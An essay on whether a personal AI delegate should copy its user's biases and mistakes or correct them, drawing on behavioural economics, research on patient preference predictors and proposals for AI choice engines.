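# Should a personal AI delegate reproduce its user's biases and mistakes?

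## What a delegate copies when it learns from its user's choices

A personal AI delegate is software that makes choices for one person, its user, based on a model of what that person would choose. It might book travel, reorder groceries, pick an insurance policy or move money between accounts. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) defines a delegate as an AI agent that a person employs to act "without reviewing its choice". In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players who used an AI adviser or coach still made their own offers, while players who used a delegate could not veto or change its move.

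The missing review matters because people make mistakes when they choose. They put off what they had planned to do, choose differently when a seller rewords the same offer, and believe false things about what they buy. A delegate that predicts its user perfectly will make the same mistakes with the user's money. Such a delegate reproduces its user, meaning that it chooses what the user would have chosen, errors included. A delegate corrects its user when it chooses something else because it judges the predicted choice to be a mistake.

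### Where the model of the user comes from

A delegate can learn from what its user does, what its user writes down, or both. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the first two sources in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. The agent's choices could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Each copy predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. A copy's match rate is the share of these choices it predicted correctly.

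The delegate with the past choices matched 74% of the new decisions, the delegate with the instructions matched 71%, and a delegate with no information about the person matched 65%. So most of the score comes from predicting what people in general choose, and the person's thirteen past choices add about nine points.

The gap in match rate between the delegate given choices and the delegate given instructions was widest for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. Some of the lotteries tested for an inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A person may prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should not change anyone's preference under the theory.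 Each additional inconsistency of this kind was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the delegate with instructions, but only 2.6 points lower for the delegate with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which their choices convey even when they cannot put them into words. That may be right, but copying a mistake raises the match rate as much as copying a complicated taste, and the choice record seems to reflect more of both than instructions do.

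A delegate can also use both a user's past choices and their instructions, but it then needs a way to settle conflicts between them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. How much a user's instructions count therefore depends partly on the model behind the delegate. Among users for whom one source produced a more accurate delegate than the other, 56% chose that delegate, which is statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

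### Four requests

Take one user who hands her delegate four requests. Each involves a different departure from the consistent, well-informed chooser of economic theory.

She asks the delegate to move money into savings each month. She has intended to do this herself for years, but when payday comes she spends the money. This is present bias: extra weight on the immediate present, which leads a person to reverse a plan when the moment arrives. The usual formula is

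U = u(0) + β × [δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …], with β below 1.

Here u(t) is the person's enjoyment in period t, δ is an ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and β is a single discount applied to everything in the future. Suppose that saving means giving up 10 units of enjoyment on payday to gain 12 later, that β is 0.7, and that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A month before payday, the loss and the gain are both in the future, so β reduces both, and saving comes out ahead by 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4. On payday, the loss is immediate and stays at 10, while the gain shrinks to 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she spends the money. If β were 1, her preference would never reverse, whatever the value of δ.

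Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles, using experiments in which people divide a budget between earlier and later dates. They found that people are present-biased on average, but that results differ widely between studies, mostly between those using money and those using other rewards. They also found some signs that researchers over-report the bias. The formula is only one model of this behaviour, and Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, place it within a wider class that they call present-focused preferences.

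The next request concerns a new appliance, for which the shop offers a 20-euro warranty against a 5% chance of a 200-euro loss. The expected loss is 10 euros, so on average the warranty costs twice what it saves. She buys it anyway, and loss aversion may explain why. A loss-averse person weights a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In the simplest version, a gain of x euros counts as x and a loss of x euros counts as λx, with λ above 1. If her λ is 2.25, the expected loss of 10 euros feels like 22.50, and 20 euros seems a fair price to avoid it.

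That much-used 2.25 rests on little evidence. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the median among 25 graduate students who answered lottery questions with no money at stake. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. The warranty breaks even at a λ of exactly 2. At the pooled mean, the risk feels like 19.55 euros and she should decline the warranty, so a small error in estimating her λ can reverse the prediction.

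The sum also assumes that she regards the 20 euros as ordinary spending. If paying the price feels like a loss, λ multiplies both sides, the comparison becomes 45 against 22.50, and loss aversion gives her no reason to buy. Brown and colleagues point out more generally that λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. The example therefore assumes that she has a λ of 2.25 and does not feel the price as a loss.

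She also asks the delegate to choose a health plan. One plan offers wider cover for 30 euros a month more than the basic one. When the insurer quotes the difference by month, she takes the wider cover, but when it quotes 360 euros a year, she stays with the basic plan. This is a framing effect, in which a person chooses differently between the same options when only their description changes. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, separates the objects on offer from the "conditions" of the choice, which include how information is presented. Because her choice depends on how the price is presented, the delegate can't predict it without assuming a particular presentation. If it predicts her response to the insurer's web page, it lets the insurer choose that presentation.

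Finally, she wants painkillers. She always buys a particular brand because she believes the generic is weaker, but the generic has the same active ingredient at the same dose. This is a factual error, a false belief about the options that affects the choice. What she wants is ordinary: relief at a reasonable price.

Misunderstandings of this kind can look like preferences for a long time. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the court summonses that New York City issued for low-level offences. About 47% of recipients failed to appear, and the courts, assuming they had chosen to stay away, threatened them with arrest warrants. When researchers redesigned the form to put the date and place near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, about 15% of the original rate. At least some of the absentees had apparently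 not understood the form. An algorithm that learned from the old attendance record could have predicted their absence quite well, but it would have been wrong to treat that absence as what they wanted.

### Predicting a user and serving one

A delegate with a match rate of 100% would leave the savings account empty, buy the warranty, choose the health plan based on the page layout and pay extra for the painkiller. It would be flawless by the measure that Ellis and Huang use. They acknowledge in their conclusion that present bias can make what people do differ from what they say, and that the user's true preferences may then be unclear. In the savings request, for example, the user tells the delegate to save, but her past choices predict that she won't.

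Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the gap between what people do and what they want with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks milk. But the owner has little self-control around Doritos, and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. It was meant to learn the owner's preferences, but it learned only what the owner will eat. They argue that more data would not help, because a longer record improves predictions of behaviour without showing how that behaviour relates to what the person wants. Similarly, another year of paydays would give the delegate a more precise estimate of how rarely its user saves, but would not show whether the user wants to save more.

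Kleinberg et al. report an audit of two Facebook algorithms. Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users and posts by white friends lower for Black users, even after the auditors allowed for interest in the content. When the auditors asked users for their deliberate preferences, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to people scrolling through posts almost automatically but thinking a little before adding a friend. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. If they are right, two delegates that learn from the same person's choices could serve her quite differently, depending on how much attention she paid when making those choices.

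*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this problem would exist even without the company's incentives. It gives the example of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Its formal model splits the user of a media platform into an impulsive part, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a forward-looking part, which decides only when the impulse is absent. If the impulsive part never acts, longer sessions mean a happier user, and the platform can infer preferences from behaviour. Once it acts, a long session may mean that the content was good or that the user could not stop. Even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare will therefore go wrong if it relies on session length.

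Kleinberg and colleagues make the contestable assumption that the forward-looking part's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks the evening with the chips also reflected a real preference will reject that assumption. The model also doesn't justify wholesale correction; a sensible host keeps refilling the salad but doesn't ban chips.

### Why inconsistent choices are a problem for economists too

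Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a practice known as revealed preference. If someone takes x when y was also available, x ranks above y for that person. Bernheim gives several possible grounds for deferring to people's choices: they may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or the choices may deserve respect in their own right. Ludwig and colleagues state more bluntly that revealed preference assumes the difference between the choice a person makes (D) and the one they would make with the available information and careful thought (D*) is zero, or too small to justify interfering. The method also requires consistent choices. It fails for the health plan because the user chooses the wider cover over the basic plan in January and the reverse in June, and no ranking of the two plans fits both choices.

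One way to resolve the inconsistency is to say that she cares about the circumstances of a choice as well as what she chooses. But then her choices may not reveal what would make her happiest. Bernheim shows this with a man who must divide some money with a partner. He always splits it evenly, because taking everything would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if someone else imposed the selfish division and left him blameless, but no choice he made could reveal this, since choosing to have it imposed would bring back the guilt. The example raises a problem for delegation, where someone or something else does make the choice.

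Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that an AI agent could follow its user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or interests, and that these can differ. He warns that people reveal preferences for things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or severe impatience. There are four views about what a personal delegate should do given this problem. The first is that it should reproduce the user's choices, errors included, because correcting them is paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good without their consent. The second is that it should choose what the user would choose after carefully processing all the information available at the time. The third, more cautious view builds on work by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It allows the delegate to act only where the user's choices agree,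 so that she never picks one option when the other is available. The fourth is that the user should decide which of her biases the delegate corrects. She could then have it hold her to the savings plan and still buy her the warranty.

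## The case for reproducing the user's choices, errors included

The simplest argument for reproducing a user's choices is that a delegate has no authority to override them. A user may spend her own money on a warranty that costs twice what it saves. If she went to the shop herself, nobody there could refuse to sell it to her because it was poor value. Her delegate's permission to spend comes entirely from her, and she never had to convince anyone that her purchases were wise. If the delegate declines the warranty for her own good, it exercises a power that the shopkeeper lacks and that she did not grant. On this view, the delegate should save her the trip and buy what she would have bought.

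Before a delegate can correct the user's mistakes, someone has to decide which choices count as mistakes, and that will usually be the company that built the delegate. A company that sells insurance, for example, might decide that the user's real interests include buying more insurance. She would find it much harder to notice this than to notice when a delegate that should copy her does something else, because she knows roughly what she would have bought.

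### A representative or a tool

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities, examines this view for choices between safer and riskier options. Under its "proxy agent" model, an AI system represents its user, and its designers should replicate the user's attitude to risk. Under its "off-the-shelf tool" model, the system is an instrument for getting good outcomes, and its designers should fix its attitude to risk, or confine it to a narrow range, to promote those outcomes. For example, a proxy agent would invest cautiously for a cautious user, while an off-the-shelf tool would take much the same risks for her as for anyone else.

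They argue that the right model depends partly on why people care about their attitudes to risk. They ask whether someone wrongs you by taking more risk on your behalf than you would accept, even if the result is good. The right model also depends on where boldness becomes recklessness. A proxy for a reckless user can endanger other people and expose its developer to legal liability, so some limits on copying the user seem necessary, however much authority she has over her own affairs.

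Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that designers can measure individual attitudes to risk well enough to copy them. They conclude from the behavioural economics literature that actual behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that people's general descriptions of how they handle risk are more reliable than their choices among lotteries. Because such descriptions are coarse, sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each user's attitude. Ellis and Huang's experiment gives the proxy model some support, because a short record of lottery choices improved the predictions. But they tested their delegates on more lotteries, so the result doesn't address the doubt about whether lottery choices predict what someone does with a pension.

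### Must a delegate share its user's caution?

Even if a delegate can measure its user's attitude to risk, there is still the question of whether it should copy it. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) considers a patient choosing between two treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it. She values every year equally. The second treatment shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral person would choose it. Many people would rather give up the two years, and a growing number of decision theorists regard both choices as rational.

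One theory that allows both comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It gives each person a function r that determines how much weight a probability receives. For a gamble with two possible outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where u measures how good an outcome is and p is the probability of the better one. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. The risky treatment is worth −18 + r(0.9) × 18, which comes to −1.8 for the neutral patient. If a patient squares the probability, r(0.9) is 0.81 and the value falls to −3.42, so she prefers to lose two years for certain. The preference switches once r(0.9) drops below about 0.89, so quite mild caution is enough.

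The warranty has the same structure. If the user values money in proportion to its amount, she should buy whenever she gives the 95% chance of no breakdown a weight below 0.9. What looked like loss aversion may then be a rational attitude to risk, leaving the delegate with no mistake to correct, at least for a single purchase. (Thoma has argued elsewhere that repeated risks need separate treatment.)

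Suppose someone else chooses for the patient and knows both her values and her attitude to risk. Thoma sets out three rules for this case: the chooser may apply any rational attitude to risk, including their own; must apply one particular attitude, such as neutrality; or must defer to the patient's. The proxy agent model uses the third rule, while the off-the-shelf tool is closest to the second.

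Intuition doesn't settle the matter. Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to another person's attitude to risk when we know it, whereas Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would choose for themselves. People also don't behave as though they had a duty to defer. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found that people's predictions of what others would decide had relatively little to do with the decisions they made for them. Depending on the situation, people were more cautious or bolder when choosing for someone else.

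One argument for deference is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are good for her. The safe treatment would then be better for a cautious patient and the risky one better for a risk-neutral patient, even if both value years of life identically. Thoma tests this by supposing that someone choosing for a cautious patient takes the gamble, and the patient is lucky and loses nothing. If the patient cares only about years of life, she has everything she wanted, even though she would not have taken the gamble herself. If she also minds the chance of disaster in itself, the chooser has deprived her of something she values, whatever the result. The argument succeeds only for a patient who minds the risk itself, and Thoma warns that the two kinds of caution will be hard to tell apart in practice. The warranty raises the same difficulty. Its 20-euro price buys something extra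 for a user who hates living with the chance of a 200-euro bill, but not for one who is merely careful with money.

Defenders of the argument from autonomy hold that respecting a person means respecting what she would choose, whether or not she ends up better off, and that doing otherwise is paternalistic. Thoma doubts that this covers every habit of choosing. Someone who always picks the left-hand of two identical lettuces has a stable disposition, but a friend who brings home the right-hand one shows her no disrespect. Attitudes to risk may matter more, perhaps as part of a person's character or as a settled resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances. Even so, a cautious person might want her agent to be more daring than she is, a possibility relevant to Nicholas Makins's work on higher-order attitudes.

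Thoma suggests that deference may matter most when someone makes a choice for another person that she would ordinarily have made herself, especially if she has given instructions. A personal delegate fits this description. But in the savings case, the user's instructions conflict with her predicted choices. If the delegate's authority comes from her, the delegate should presumably do what she authorised. The argument from authority therefore supports copying her behaviour only where she hasn't asked for something else.

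A new delegate may have no information about its user's attitude to risk. Buchak's rule is then to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, because no reasonable person could fault the chooser for it. Thoma points out that Buchak does not explain why excessive caution should be easier to excuse than excessive boldness. A user would have good reason to complain if her delegate kept all her savings in cash for thirty years.

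### Opportunity when preferences are unstable

The economist Robert Sugden offers a different reason to leave people's choices alone in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Welfare economists usually ask whether people get what they prefer, which assumes that their preferences are fairly stable. Sugden asks instead whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. Someone whose preferences change with her mood, or with the wording of an offer, still has an interest in that opportunity, even if she doesn't yet know what she will choose. An insurer that keeps both health plans on sale serves that interest, whichever one she picks. Sugden therefore doesn't need to look for consistent preferences beneath people's choices, an approach he criticises at length.

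This is awkward to apply to a delegate, because a delegate uses up the opportunity by choosing. Once it has signed her up for the basic plan, she can no longer choose the wider cover that year. Reproducing her choices preserves part of what Sugden values, since what she gets still depends on what she would have wanted, whereas correcting a choice removes that dependence. But the delegate predicts what she would have wanted using a model built from her past, so if she changed her mind this morning, it will act on last month's preference.

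Sugden's argument therefore seems to favour a delegate that keeps the user's options open over one that predicts her choices perfectly. Such a delegate would prefer refundable tickets, wait until the deadline when waiting is free, and make choices that are easy to reverse. The argument also gives no reason to forbid correction the user asks for. If she wants a delegate that overrules her on payday and is willing to pay for it, refusing to sell her one takes away an opportunity.

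### A predictor for patients nobody can ask

The most developed proposal for replicating one person's choices comes from medicine. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, their relatives often have to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard that lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which relatives predicted patients' choices only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. Earp and colleagues would instead further train a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, health records and answers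 to questionnaires.

Earp and colleagues give the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women of her background would refuse it, while her own writing might show that she would accept. They argue that one way to respect her autonomy is simply to "get the right answer", meaning the choice she would make now if she could. Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of a husband who remembers what she said she wanted but never learned why.

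Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues restated the proposal two years later in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but had not yet finished and tested a prototype of their own. They report that another team, using a different form of machine learning, had reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, about as good as typical estimates for relatives or better. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% would want doctors to use a preference predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, according to a review of the debate by Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). Supporters wanted treatment that matched their preferences, or wanted to spare their relatives, but neither reason settles what a doctor should do when the preference rests on a mistake.

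Refolo and colleagues record the objection that patients sometimes choose against their own values because of distress, fear, outside pressure or a poor understanding of their options. In a 2024 editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues give the example of a woman whose posts might consistently suggest that she would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they had expected, but Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect that a "successful" algorithm "would simply mirror these mispredictions". The woman's error is about her own future, and correcting it is much harder than reading a painkiller's label. But if her refusal rests on that error, a more accurate predictor makes doctors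 more likely to act on the error.

Earp and colleagues reply to a similar worry by arguing that relatives misjudge patients too, and that anyone who dismisses the predictor because people are poor judges of their future preferences would also have to dismiss advance directives, the documents in which people set out their wishes ahead of time. This is a fair answer for unconscious patients, but a weaker one for a personal delegate, whose user is awake and can answer questions.

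In their other reply, even these leading advocates of replicating a patient abandon the idea of copying her mistakes. The commentator Schwan had asked whether the predictor should aim at the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her values, and they chose her values. They say the predictor should not reproduce decisions that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state. Doctors therefore should not withhold intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped the patient from consenting. The needle case is easy, though, because an unconscious patient won't feel the needle, whereas a delegate's user will notice that she can't spend her pay.

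The test they recommend also fits the old aim better than the new one. Researchers would give competent people hypothetical medical scenarios and compare their answers with the predictions. If someone's fear of needles affects her answers, a predictor that reproduces that effect will score higher than one that leaves it out.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes replacing models that predict a patient's preferences with a search tool that finds relevant statements in her records and displays them word for word. If the records contain her own views on the decision, her relatives and doctors should read them, with the date and the context, because training a model on them discards any sign that she was joking or angry. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns in the general population and may present a guess in the patient's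 own style.

The same tool would help a personal delegate, because people often give a reason when they say what they want. A model trained on the user's purchases will buy the branded painkiller. But a delegate that searches her messages might find that she told her sister generics are weaker, and it can check that claim.

### Copying ends and copying beliefs

If the delegate must reproduce the user's choices without exception, it should still buy the brand, because she would. But the arguments for deference give this little support. Thoma assumes throughout that the chooser and the patient agree on how likely each outcome is, so her question does not arise in the painkiller case, where the delegate and the user disagree only about the facts. The argument from interests supports buying the generic, which gives the user the same relief for less money. The argument from autonomy gives slightly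 more support for buying the brand, because that was the user's decision, but she made it only because she thought the generic was weaker.

Unlike her ends, a user's beliefs can be false. If she likes her coffee strong, no fact could show her to be wrong. But her belief about the generic painkiller is a claim about the world, and she would normally drop it if she learned it was false. When she asks for the stronger painkiller, she means whichever one is actually stronger. A delegate that copies her ends should therefore use the best information it can find, and one that also copies her false beliefs will often defeat those ends. It is hard to think of anyone who would want a false belief copied for its own sake.

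A defender of reproduction can still say that the delegate may have misread her. She might like the familiar box or want to support the company that makes it, and these are goals in their own right. She might also get more relief from a pill she trusts, which would make the brand worth more to her than the label suggests. The delegate can also be wrong about the facts. An identical ingredient at an identical dose is about the clearest evidence a shop can offer, but it is much harder to tell whether a cheaper mattress will last as long, and a delegate that overrules her on weak evidence may only replace her error with its own. When a mistake costs a few euros, the delegate could buy the brand this time and tell her what the generic contains. Her next choice would then show whether she chose the brand because of a mistaken belief about the generic.

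Copying the user's ends, and perhaps her attitude to risk, is much easier to defend than copying everything. This approach handles the painkiller sensibly and may justify buying the warranty, but it doesn't settle what the delegate should do about the savings. On payday, the user knows what is in her account and what she had planned to do with it, so there is no false belief to set aside. She wants to have saved, and she also wants to spend the money now. A delegate copying her ends still has to decide which of these to act on.

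## The case for choosing what the user would choose on careful reflection

One way to decide between the wish to have saved and the wish to spend is to ask what the user would do if she thought the matter through. Ludwig and colleagues build a general framework on this question, using their distinction between D, what a person actually chooses, and D*, her considered choice. Both depend on X, which covers her preferences and circumstances, so two people can have different considered choices without either being wrong. The gap between D and D* is her error:

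ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X).

Suppose the user saves nothing on payday but would save 100 euros after careful thought. Her error is −100 euros. A delegate that aims at D, her actual choice, also saves nothing, while one that aims at D*, her choice on reflection, has to estimate the error and remove it.

The formula shows what older approaches assume. Revealed preference sets ε to zero or close to it. A nudge steers people towards one option while leaving the others available, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. It makes sense if everyone errs in the same direction, or if most people do and the planner accepts some harm to the rest. But suppose the user's neighbour saves 50 euros a month while facing eviction, and on reflection he would put the money towards the rent. His error is +50, and a nudge to save more would increase it. A recommender system offers each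 person what similar people have chosen, which works if their mistakes cancel out. If everyone like the user overspends on payday, the system will recommend overspending.

Ludwig and colleagues take their goal from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral views to rest on considered judgment and called the result "reflective equilibrium". They extend the idea to everyday decisions. A considered choice doesn't require foresight. If the user saves 100 euros and unexpectedly loses her job a week later, saving was still her considered choice. She also doesn't have to do the reflecting herself, because the choice matters, not how she reached it. They mostly have in mind a "thought partner" that helps a person decide, but this part of their account also allows for a delegate that does the thinking for her. They acknowledge that sparing people the effort may deprive them of some of the benefits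 of deciding for themselves.

### What workers chose after talking it through

Supporters' main example is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement-savings programme that the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. In its first trial, an investment consultant offered to discuss savings with 315 employees, and 286 accepted. Of those, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start with their next pay rise, and 16% didn't raise them at all. A single higher default for the whole company would not have reflected these differences.

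The 56% is hard to interpret. A worker with no money to spare this month has good reason to wait for a rise, and the consultant reported that most of the workers could barely make ends meet. But present bias predicts the same choice, because agreeing to start saving in six months puts both the sacrifice and the reward in the future, as the user's plan does a month before payday. Some of the workers who waited may have been as biased as ever and found a way of saving that their bias didn't obstruct. Finding such a way is useful, but it isn't clearly what they would choose on careful reflection.

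The consultant also influenced the answers. The planning software usually recommended the most that the plan's rules allowed, and workers who saw such a figure typically did nothing. So the consultant first asked how much each worker was willing to save, and recommended an increase of at most 5% unless the worker was ready for more. A different limit might have produced a different split in the answers.

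Ludwig and colleagues point out that someone whose employer automatically enrols her in a savings plan may not notice, and may then borrow more because she has less money at the end of the month. Similarly, a user whose delegate saves 100 euros without telling her might put 100 euros on a credit card. How much she should save depends on what she will do with the rest of her money, which the delegate only partly controls. The delegate therefore has a practical reason to discuss the amount with her before payday, even if it can already guess her answer.

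### Recognising a considered choice

A delegate that aims at D* also needs a way to tell when it has found D*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest looking for choices that stay the same. A company could test for this by giving a small random sample of users further information, other suggestions or a new description of the same options. Users who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change their minds.

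One such test is to tell the user what the generic painkiller contains and see whether she switches. For the health plan, a delegate could show her the monthly and yearly prices together, then check a week later whether she makes the same choice when she sees only one.

Many ordinary choices would fail such a test. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study in which students imagined running a company that had nearly finished developing a plane when a rival produced a better and cheaper one. About 85% said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When the researchers left out the money already spent, most students refused to invest. Ludwig and his colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, an off-the-shelf language model, which advised ignoring the earlier spending. They wonder whether 85% would still invest after reading that advice, but don't report testing this.

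Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect. On payday, the user may listen to every argument for saving, agree with all of them and still spend the money. Her choice would then pass the test, even though it is the one she wanted help with. The test can also reject a sound choice. Ludwig and colleagues say a considered choice should withstand persuasive tactics, among other things, but a good enough salesman can talk a thoughtful person out of a sound decision.

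Where the test fails, a delegate could use what psychologists know about particular biases. The gambler's fallacy, for example, is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. A doctor's diagnosis is therefore probably closer to considered judgment after a mix of positive and negative cases than after a dozen positives in a row. But most such findings give only the direction of the error, and to get from D to D* the delegate also needs the size of the error, preferably for this user.

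### Sellers and choice engines

Even a rough estimate of D* may serve the user better than what a seller wants her to choose. Regulators have tried to protect consumers with fixed rules, but firms have found ways around them. Credit card companies in the United States, for instance, had to state the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years. This hardly changed what people paid, perhaps because the companies put the figure on the monthly statement rather than where customers paid.

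Ludwig and colleagues use the term "adaptive armor" for software that reads each new offer as it appears, and they compare it to a spam filter. They gave a language model two confusing credit card offers, and it produced plain summaries that made the late fees easier to see. They expect anyone who reads the summaries to understand the cards better, and the method to keep working if the issuer changes tactics. Both claims are plausible, but the demonstration involved no borrowers and no issuer trying to fool the model. The benefit is easier to see for the health plan, because a delegate that puts both prices into the same units stops the insurer from choosing how they are presented, although the delegate still has to pick a plan.

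The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed something similar for consumers in general. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) describes AI systems that would help people whose lack of information or behavioural biases lead them to make choices that harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, he wants these systems to be tailored to each user and to leave users free to choose. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the systems to exploit consumers, and that the systems may be biased themselves. *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025) adds that the systems may deceive or manipulate people, and calls for legal safeguards.

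This proposal relies heavily on the user's freedom to refuse. She can ignore a choice engine's advice, but a delegate can buy the cheaper car insurance before she has seen the alternatives. To offer her the same protection, the delegate must ask first or make choices she can easily undo.

### Better off by whose judgement?

Sunstein and Thaler wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine what this phrase could mean when people's judgements are inconsistent. The closest thing to an answer they find in *Nudge* is its description of bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

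This requires much more than the considered choice D*, which takes only careful thought about the information available. On payday, a user with complete self-control would carry out her savings plan by definition. A user who merely thinks hard might still spend the money, and Ludwig and colleagues would then have to accept spending as her considered choice. They note that over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 in one survey wished they had saved more, which suggests that many people come to regret spending. But people that age have already enjoyed the money they spent, and it is easy to wish they had saved more when they no longer have to give anything up to do so.

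Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can correct biases while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. A critic in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* asks who decides what an unbiased version of the user would want. Someone has to classify a late-night snack as a lapse of self-control or as a pleasure the user is entitled to, and the critic thinks the engine will end up doing it. Sunstein is aware of this worry, and in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he summarises the view that people may simply like brownies and fudge, without any present bias.

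The critic adds that the engine's advice will gradually change what the user wants until she wants whatever it recommends, which the critic calls "constitutional drift". Such drift would also undermine the stability test. A user who had come to want whatever the engine recommends would give the same answer however anyone described the options, so she would seem to have reached her considered choice.

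The other objection in *Brave New Nudge* comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people develop judgement only by making choices. The paper cites a 2025 study in which school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. This is a fair warning about education, but students do practice problems to learn, whereas most people who delegate their grocery orders don't want to get better at ordering groceries. A delegate that copied all the user's mistakes would deprive her of just as much practice, so Mill's argument is a reason to delegate less. The question of who defines what an unbiased version of the user would choose, however, is a problem only for delegates that correct mistakes.

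### Removing the bias by calculation

A delegate's builder could partly answer the critic by using a published method to calculate, from the user's past choices, what she would choose if she were unbiased. The method, called preference purification, removes the estimated effect of bias to recover the preferences assumed to lie beneath it. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) offered a numerical version for cases such as a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only her survey answers about hypothetical gambles to go on. Such answers are often inconsistent, because two standard ways of asking about the same state of health produce different values. Bleichrodt and his colleagues prefer to have someone sit down with the patient and let her reconsider her answers, and they intend the calculation for cases where nobody can.

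The method assumes that people choose as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes but should choose by expected utility. The analyst uses a person's choices to estimate three things: a basic utility for each outcome, a loss weight λ, and a function that gives some probabilities more or less weight than they should have. The analyst then sets λ to 1, restores the true probabilities, and uses the basic utilities to calculate the expected utility of each option.

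In the warranty example, the user's λ of 2.25 makes the risk feel like 22.50 euros, so the delegate predicts that she will pay 20 euros to avoid it. With λ at 1, the risk counts as 10 euros, which is less than the price, so the delegate declines the warranty.

The result would be the same if her mistake were in the probabilities. If she had no loss aversion but treated a 5% chance as 11%, she would value the risk at 22 euros and still buy. With the true probability, she would value it at 10 euros. The delegate doesn't need to know which distortion affected her choice if it has measured her basic utilities correctly.

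In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two ways of asking. This is evidence that prospect theory explains why the methods disagree, but it doesn't show that patients would accept the corrected values as their own.

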